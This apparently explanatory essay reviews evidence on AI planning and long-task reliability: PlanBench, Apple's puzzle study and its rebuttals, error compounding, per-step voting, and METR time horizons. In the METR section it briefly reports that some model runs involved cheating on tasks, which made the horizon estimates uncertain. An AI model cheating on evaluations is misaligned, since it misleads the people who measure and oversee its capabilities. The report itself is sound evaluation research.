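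Planning problems are a good test of the objection. Researchers can make them as large as they like by adding trucks or blocks, and a simple program can check any plan by carrying out its actions one at a time. Researchers can also disguise a problem by replacing names such as "stack" and "block" with meaningless ones. The disguised problem has the same solutions, so a model that only recalls familiar text should do much worse on it.

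The tests show only whether a trained model can handle planning problems as they get larger. They don't measure sample complexity directly, because outsiders don't know how many planning examples were in a commercial model's training data.

### The PlanBench record

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) introduced a set of these tests because questions about everyday plans can't be used to tell whether a model has worked out its answer or remembered it. The most widely used part has 600 Blocksworld problems, which involve three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps to solve.

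*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the scores of ten language models on Blocksworld and a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. With no worked example in its prompt, GPT-4 solved 35% of the ordinary problems and one of the 600 disguised ones. The best model on ordinary Blocksworld, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. None of the ten reached 5% on the disguised version, even with a worked example in the prompt. Even when the prompt also explained how to translate the disguised names back into ordinary ones, GPT-4 solved only 10%.

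In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues disguised the problems in a new way, using random strings that the model couldn't have seen in training, it still solved 37.3%.

The next test used larger problems without any disguise, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. The model solved only 26 of 110, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. Part of the drop may have come from an apparent limit on how much this early version could write per problem.

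The o1-preview model also did badly on problems with no solution. Out of 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a complete but useless plan for 54. Running it cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each. A follow-up paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found that o1 did better when an outside verifier checked its plans.

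Later models without this kind of training still depended heavily on familiar names. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 92% of 300 Blocksworld puzzles but only 18% of the disguised versions. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, did well on both. It typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of written reasoning to solve a disguised puzzle, far more than for an ordinary one.

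Disguising only some of the names also lowers accuracy. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave the older model Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems with a growing share of the names replaced. It solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. The problems were otherwise the same, so the names must account for the fall, though 40 problems are too few to measure it precisely.

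This doesn't prove that the model was recalling memorised plans, because meaningful names also help a reader keep track of the rules. A person would probably make more mistakes too if "pick up" and "on the table" were replaced with random strings.

### Hundreds of blocks

PlanBench's original problems soon became so easy that they no longer distinguished the best models from one another. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, using the settings of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. A separate program checked each plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. The language models couldn't run code or use other tools.

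The comparison included LAMA, a conventional planner that earlier studies often used as a baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks. Each planner had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core.

| Solver | Tasks solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Tasks solved with disguised names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
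| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 solved only 3 of these 45 Blocksworld tasks, although it scored 92% on the other set of puzzles, so a high score on one set of Blocksworld problems is weak evidence that a model can solve larger ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45, and Scorpion Maidu solved 29.

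Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were disguised. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the puzzle anyway, for example by identifying a grid with objects to push as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It recognised the puzzle in only four of the eight kinds of task. But with the names disguised, it solved seven fewer tasks in those four kinds and seven fewer in the other four, so recognising the puzzle doesn't seem to explain its success.

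In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the short rule of putting every block on the table first, which works for any number of blocks. The model may have learned this rule from texts that describe it rather than from solved puzzles. The objection assumes that a network learns a function from example problems and their answers, but a network trained on text can sometimes learn a rule from a few sentences.

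Conventional planners still need far less computing power and memory. They usually solve a task within seconds on one core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of specialised memory to run. They are also clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, between the releases of o1 and GPT-5, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles and reported that the models fail completely once a puzzle is large enough (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*).

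In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one empty space between them, and have to swap sides without moving backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle is a version of Blocksworld that allows only three stacks, so the solver can't spread all the blocks out on the table.

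The number of moves grows at very different rates in different puzzles. To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

| Puzzle | Size n | Fewest moves | Size at which reasoning models failed |
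|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Actor–agent pairs | Roughly proportional to n | About 3 (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly proportional to n | 30 for DeepSeek-R1 |

Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, to versions that answer without long reasoning. They gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. On small puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did about as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones.

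As the puzzles grew larger, the reasoning models wrote longer reasoning at first, then shorter reasoning near the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though they were mostly well below their output limits. The drop was steepest for OpenAI's o3-mini and milder for Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues added a step-by-step solution algorithm to the prompt for two of the puzzles, but the models still failed at about the same sizes. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out a procedure as well as finding one.

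That conclusion is better supported for the Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping. The Hanoi algorithm produces the correct moves one after another. The Checker Jumping algorithm tries possible moves and backs up whenever it gets stuck, so carrying it out by hand can take many more steps than the solution contains. A model may fail to finish such a search even if it can follow simple instructions.

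### Were the tests fair?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared within days and argued that the apparent failures came from the design of the experiments. The paper credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One complaint was that the largest puzzles exceeded the models' output limits. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues later removed sizes above 12. But the models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, where the full list takes only about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short. In an informal replication, one model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

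Shortened answers can't explain all the failures, because leaving out the rest of a list doesn't make the earlier moves wrong. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. They also found that Claude sometimes went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with 10, which is odd if it was following the same procedure.

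Lawsen was clearly right about River Crossing. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, and the original paper counted these cases as failures. Lawsen says models got no credit for recognising the puzzle was impossible, but gives no figures for how often they did. The o1-preview results on impossible Blocksworld problems suggest that we can't assume models will recognise an impossible puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the unsolvable cases and noted that their models had mostly failed with three or more pairs anyway.

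Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for a plan with the fewest moves, which can be much harder to find than one that merely works. The simulator would have accepted a longer plan, but a model following the instructions might have wasted effort shortening it. The prompt printed in the later version of the paper omits this requirement.

In one reply, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves themselves. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a reliable estimate.

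Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are common on the web, so a model can copy one without understanding the puzzle. Their doubt about understanding is reasonable, but a correct program gives the right moves for every size of the puzzle. A network that copied one from the web therefore got the whole normative function from a few lines of text.

It is also unclear why listing the moves should be the test of human-level intelligence, since most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake if they wrote out 1,023 moves by hand.

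### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the complaints about output limits and impossible puzzles using Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked the model for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They had trouble with as few as four disks, and usually went back and forth without making an illegal move or finishing.

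So output length wasn't the whole explanation. However, restarting from the middle of a solution may add a difficulty, because the model has to work out which part of the procedure it has reached. The results therefore don't show that the model would have failed on problems of the same size if it could have written the whole solution in one go.

The River Crossing results changed much more. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, with up to 100 pairs and boats that held two, three or four people. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which the models Apple tested had failed. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three.

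A puzzle with 100 pairs can be easier than one with five if the boat is larger. If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring it back, repeating this until everyone is across. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so every crossing is safe. If the boat holds three, two pairs don't fit, and the solver has to split people up in a way that remains safe on both banks.

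Newer models have also done better at the Tower of Hanoi. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini alone solved 73% of a sample of Hanoi problems of increasing length, and that a system of several cooperating agents raised this to 91%.

In a larger study from April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy still often fell by more than 50% once the puzzles passed a certain size, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

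They see a sudden drop in success as a sign that models rely on fragile rules of thumb, since genuine reasoning should get worse gradually. But they also give a formula in which a small, constant chance of error at each move makes the chance of success fall very quickly as the number of moves grows. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a model that reasoned equally well at every size would show a sudden drop.

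The Apple paper's finding that 2025 reasoning models often broke down on long Hanoi solutions has therefore held up, and output limits explain only part of the failure. Its broader claim that these models lack general problem-solving ability beyond a certain problem size has held up less well. The size at which they fail depends on the puzzle and the model, and it is much larger for newer models.

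### Steps, choices and familiarity

A planning problem can be difficult because it takes many steps, because the right choice at each step is hard to find, or because it is unlike anything the model has seen. Most of these experiments changed more than one of those factors at once.

The number of moves a problem requires predicts failure fairly well within a single type of puzzle but badly across different types. Every reasoning model that Shojaee and colleagues tested got worse as a given puzzle needed more moves. But the models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi problems that took about 100 moves and failed at River Crossing and Checker Jumping problems that took about 10.

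Extra steps can cause failure even when the other two kinds of difficulty stay the same. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave models the first part of a randomly generated logical formula and some data, and asked for the next term. The number of possible next terms was the same at every depth, and a random formula is very unlikely to be in the training data. To find the next term, the model had to work out the effect of all the earlier terms on the data. Without tools, accuracy collapsed as the formula grew, though the largest models could handle longer formulas before this happened. Accuracy didn't collapse when the models could write and run code. The task isn't a planning puzzle, but the results show that models can fail because they have to keep track of a longer calculation.

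Lawsen proposes looking at the number of choices at each step instead. The Tower of Hanoi never has more than three legal moves at a time, and a simple rule always picks the right one. In Blocksworld, the number of possible moves grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks. This helps explain why models could make 100 correct Hanoi moves and still fail at much shorter puzzles.

More choices don't always make a puzzle harder, though. If we ignore the safety rule, the first crossing with five pairs and a boat for three has 175 possible boatloads. With 100 pairs and a boat for four, it has about 66 million, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on that version. Extra choices make a puzzle harder when several moves look sensible and the solver must look ahead to find the right one, but not when an obvious rule picks a good move.

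Success varied widely by type of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks and 44 of the 45 Childsnack tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well when plans repeat the same pattern of actions. GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for Miconic, a problem about running a lift. But Gemini solved only 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, where pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. It also solved only 16 of the 45 Rovers tasks, while LAMA, a conventional search planner, solved 34.

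Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a similar split in smaller open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Two separate abilities explained most of the pattern in the models' answers to 1,040 questions about planning. The ability to judge whether an action is possible and what it would change improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The ability to judge which states or actions are reachable at all, and which conditions every successful plan must meet along the way, barely improved, even when the models could keep files of explored states and dead ends. Much larger models may behave differently, but the result suggests that scale can improve individual steps without improving the search for a plan.

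Familiarity was the best predictor of success for earlier models. GPT-4 solved a third of the small Blocksworld problems, but almost none when the names were changed. In Debnath and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2.5-72B solved almost no delivery problems, even when the shortest plans had only a few steps. The effect of changing the names has since shrunk quickly. On the larger tasks, it reduced the number solved by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

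Shojaee and colleagues suspected that River Crossing was hard for their models because larger versions are rare on the web. That may be true of those models, but it can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with 100 pairs than with five, since versions with 100 pairs are surely even rarer.

For the strongest models working without tools, the best predictor of failure therefore seems to be how far ahead the solver has to look to choose between actions, followed by the number of steps. The evidence for this ranking is indirect, because no one has varied all three kinds of difficulty separately in the same puzzle with current models. The evidence also fits the objection's third premise only partly. When a simple rule determines each action, models can solve problems far too large for them to have memorised the answers. When they have to search, they still fail more often on larger problems,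 but nobody has shown that fixing this would take exponentially more training examples, and better search might be enough.

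## Do small errors ruin long tasks?

Small errors ruin a long task if they go uncorrected and are too frequent for the number of steps. Language models often make more mistakes as a task goes on. But models that reason before answering get much further before failing, and one system that chooses each step by vote has completed more than a million steps without an error.

### The compounding argument

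In March 2023, at a debate on the philosophy of deep learning, LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun's worry was that every token has some chance of taking the answer off course, and that the model can't recover. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ.

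To find the length that the model completes half the time, set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and solve for n, which gives ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 90% |

LeCun used this reasoning on his slide to argue against language models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue for scaling them up. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially.

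Each doubling of a task's length requires halving the error rate, but the formula doesn't show how hard that is. The required reliability also depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Column addition takes one step per digit, so twice as many digits require half the error rate. In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of moves doubles with every disk. To finish half the time, a model needs an error rate of about one in 1,500 moves with ten disks and one in 1.5 million with twenty.

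### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

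Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could already do a single step. A test of single steps would not show this benefit of size.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Possible causes included the growing length of the text and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's previous answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the record had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, so size largely fixed the problem of length. Models did worse the more errors the record contained, and size didn't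 fix that. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Reasoning did fix the problem. Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because training by reward trains models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that these models aren't given their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

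In another test, the researchers gave each model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, couldn't get past six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected any, it would have made about one error in 10,000 steps. But the model may need fewer successive steps than there are words, because a sum can be split into parts and added in any order.

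So LeCun's calculation can overestimate the chance of success when a model has its earlier mistakes in its input, and underestimate it when the model can detect and correct them. It is correct only when each step is independent of the others, which engineers can arrange.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without special training in reasoning. For each move, they started a new call to the model with the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next call. They left out the rest of the history, so a long record of moves couldn't cause errors.

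GPT-4.1-mini made an error on about one move in 1,000, so on its own it would have made roughly a thousand errors in the full puzzle. To catch them, the system queried the model several times for each move and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other answer.

Suppose the model is right with probability p and all its errors go to a single wrong answer, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the wrong one wins with probability

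1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

With p at 99.9% and a required lead, k, of three votes, the chance of getting a given step wrong is about one in a billion, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. With p at only 99%, a lead of four votes would give about a 99% chance of a perfect solution. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the puzzle's length.

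It is important to vote on each move separately. Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting helped only marginally when a model carried out many steps before answering. If a model gets 99% of steps right, only 37% of its 100-step answers are entirely correct, and the wrong ones can differ in many ways. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for reliable voting rises exponentially with the number of steps in each answer.

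The calculation also requires errors to be independent from one vote to the next, which wasn't quite true. A few moves were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system threw out answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. This made it less common for the first two votes on a move to both be wrong.

People supplied much of this design. They put the strategy in the prompt, split the puzzle into single moves and decided what information each call would receive. They also chose the voting rule and the grounds for rejecting an answer. Models often produce the same strategy when nobody gives them one, so supplying it may not have helped much. But the strategy makes every step easy. A standard method for an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the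 same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

The run therefore refutes the claim that errors must eventually make a language model fail at a long task. It doesn't show that a model can find the right way to divide up an unfamiliar problem. In early experiments, Meyerson and colleagues had models work out for themselves how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers, with promising results. They leave open whether every important problem can be divided into steps that are each easy enough.

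### METR's time horizon

Most real work doesn't divide into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts. This is different from how long the model can work, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

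To estimate a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve for its chance of success against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results.

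The first results, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes, and by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered this much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

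Few of METR's tasks were still hard for the models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating made the estimates even less certain. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

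METR added longer tasks for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. But the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimated rather than measured.

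The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in those times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The horizons are also much shorter for other kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people it times are new to them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with company data on real work at OpenAI and Google. For an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon at Google. Faisal puts the OpenAI horizon at about 16 minutes and the Google one at about nine. Real work often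 depends on knowledge of the project and has no automatic test for success, so the comparison doesn't prove that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord thought METR's first results fit LeCun's formula. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate would then halve each time the task got longer by the model's 50% horizon, just as the amount of a radioactive substance halves with each half-life.

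If the proposal is right, the horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the horizon for 50%, and the horizon for 99% should be about a seventieth. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than two minutes.

Newer results don't fit a constant failure rate well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. Later analysts fitted curves in which the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, and in 2026 Ord concluded that the failure rate probably isn't constant after all.

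Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't tell from the curves whether the risk of failure changes during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a half-life of ten minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. At first its average risk of failure is about 3.5% a minute. After an hour it has failed nearly all the hard tasks, and the average risk for the remaining attempts is about 0.2% a minute. The risk seems to have fallen fifteenfold, although it was constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original proposal.

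METR's data do contain differences like this. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of every task carried the same risk of failure, GPT-5 should have had mixed results on nearly all of these tasks. Many of its failures therefore depend on the task, and aren't just slips that another attempt might avoid.

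Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B had to calculate a chain of numbers, multiplying each by one given number and adding another to get the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same 24 steps began a chain of 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same effect with longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct halfway value and asked for the second half as a separate task, its error rate fell to about that of a short chain.

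This helps explain why Meyerson and colleagues could rely on a constant error rate. Each call to their model was a new one-step task, however many disks the puzzle had. If a model works through the whole puzzle in one go, its error rate may not stay constant.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks can reveal more than a single curve because they help separate hard tasks from bad luck. Zhao used METR's repeated runs this way and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task. For some of the strongest models, the runs suggested that the risk rises. But this interpretation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, and that assumption failed in Zhao's own experiment.

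### Longer tasks and harder functions

Time horizons measure how reliably a model works through many steps and recovers from problems. Kwa and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The third premise of the old objection is instead about how many more examples a network needs to learn the function for a larger problem.

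Human working time doesn't measure problem size in that sense. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a team could divide them up. Longer tasks in its collection are usually different tasks, which may need unfamiliar knowledge or harder decisions as well as more steps. Difficulty also doesn't rise steadily with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

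Companies also change their training data between models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which companies were already training their models to solve. So the horizon could have grown because developers supplied many more examples of such work. The chart doesn't show how much training each model had, so it can't rule this out.

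The running totals and the million-move puzzle are better evidence against the third premise, because a single trained model handled longer versions of a problem without further training.

Voting can't replace a step that the network hasn't learned, because it works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model usually chooses the wrong push in a hard Sokoban position, a vote over a thousand attempts makes the wrong push more certain to win. Voting therefore leaves open the original question of how many examples the network would need to correct that choice.

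Some of METR's newest tasks are hard because they require good judgement rather than many steps. In one, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at designing evaluations. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to measure a trend, and no program can mark the answers, so developers can't easily generate more examples to train on.

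## Are the systems that succeed still pure neural networks?

Few successful systems are pure neural networks, if "pure" means that only a network runs while the system works. AlphaGo used a search program to choose its moves, and today's coding agents run other programs and read the results. But in 2025 two networks that only wrote text reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In most current systems, the network generates the ideas, and other programs do calculations, look things up or check results.

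If a system succeeded mainly because of search or hand-written logic, its success would be weak evidence that scaling neural networks to brain size will produce human-level intelligence.

### Degrees of purity

The purest system is a network that answers in a single pass. A network that writes a chain of thought is almost as pure, because it adds only its own text. A system is clearly mixed when the network can use something else while it works, such as a search program, a verifier or a Python interpreter.

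Training makes it harder to say whether a reasoning model is purely a neural network. The model may practise for months with a verifier, a program that checks its answers, and then work without one. When someone uses it, it is only a network writing steps, but it would not have learned those steps without the verifier. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose research group built PlanBench, describes such training as compiling the verifier's signal into the network.

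| System | What runs when it answers | Main sources of training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's chess network (2024) | One pass for each legal move | Stockfish's move values |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Networks and a tree search | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaProof (2024) | A network, a tree search and a proof checker | Verdicts from the proof checker |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model (2025) | A network writing steps | Human text, then rewards |
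| Coding agents (2026) | A network writing steps, and any program it chooses to run | Human text, then rewards, often from automatic tests |

### From AlphaGo to the Olympiad

DeepMind measured how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely from self-play. The program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network chose moves by itself. Despite this large drop, the network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion two years earlier, which was rated 3,144 with search.

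AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, applied a similar method to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A network proposes steps, a search tries combinations of them, and Lean rejects invalid steps. DeepMind trained AlphaProof on about 80 million problem statements that another model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematics problems. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations of the problem and trained further on those before answering.

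At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program called AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, just enough for gold. Both read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the contestants' time limit. OpenAI's model had no internet access or other tools. Google's explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, and its instructions included general hints about Olympiad problems. A system from the start-up Harmonic, which used Lean, also solved five of the six.

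So by 2025 models could solve this kind of problem without a proof checker, although a checker still guaranteed that a proof was right. The companies haven't published enough about training to show how much of the unaided models' ability came from training with verifiers.

### One model, with and without help

Comparing different systems can't separate the contribution of a tool from that of a better network. Testing the same model with and without the tool is more informative.

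| Model | Test | Alone | With help | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld | 35% | 82% | A verifier's comments, for up to 15 rounds |
| GPT-4 | Disguised Blocksworld | Under 1% | 10% | The same |
| OpenAI's o3 | AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 88.9% | 98.4% | Python |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions | 25.4% | 38.6% | Tools such as code and web search |

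Kambhampati's group ran the GPT-4 tests, though the figures for GPT-4 with help come from only 50 problems of each type. The companies reported the other two results.

Access to Python cut o3's errors on AIME to about a seventh. AIME suits a model with Python unusually well, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a short program can sometimes find it by trying the possibilities. Grok 4's gain is harder to interpret because web search supplies facts as well as calculation.

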